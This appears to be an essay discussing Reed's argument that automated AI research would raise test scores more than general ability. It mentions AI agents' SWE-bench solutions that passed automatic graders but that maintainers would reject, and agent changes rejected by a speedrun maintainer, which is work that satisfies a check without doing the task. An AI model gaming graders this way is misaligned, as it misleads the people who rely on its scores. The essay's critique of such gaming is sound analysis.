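Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated research in an isolated data center would raise test scores without producing general ability. AI models become good at what they can practice, but companies have no record of the steps involved in most work. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work itself. Books and articles describe how to negotiate or run a company, but training on them is like learning chess from commentary without seeing a game.

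Reed considers three ways around this problem. More efficient learning would not help where no relevant data exists. Simulations would not help much either, because a laboratory can't score a skill it doesn't understand, and nobody can simulate customers' preferences before customers act on them. AI researchers might instead design a model that learns quickly once it is deployed, but they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which design learns best.

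One of Reed's examples is SWE-bench, a set of automatically graded programming problems. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accepted. The speedrun's maintainer also rejected some of the agents' changes.

The argument is strongest against a laboratory cut off from the world. AI companies release their models, and they learn things from customers' complaints and purchases that they don't learn from benchmarks. Reed accepts this and concludes that general ability will spread through the economy one field at a time, as companies use AI for real work. It could still spread quickly if companies adopt AI quickly.

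Some abilities may also transfer from measured work to other tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, although they remain weaker at them than at programming. An AI system that improved only what computers can score could still speed up work in software, mathematics and much of chip design. AlphaEvolve's gains all come from work that computers can score, and Google uses them to run its physical data centers.

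Companies that automate research could still repeat the mistake of the shipyards that tested steel for strength but not for cracking in the cold. If they keep thousands of changes a year because the changes raise a benchmark score, they will also keep some that make their models worse in ways the benchmark doesn't measure.
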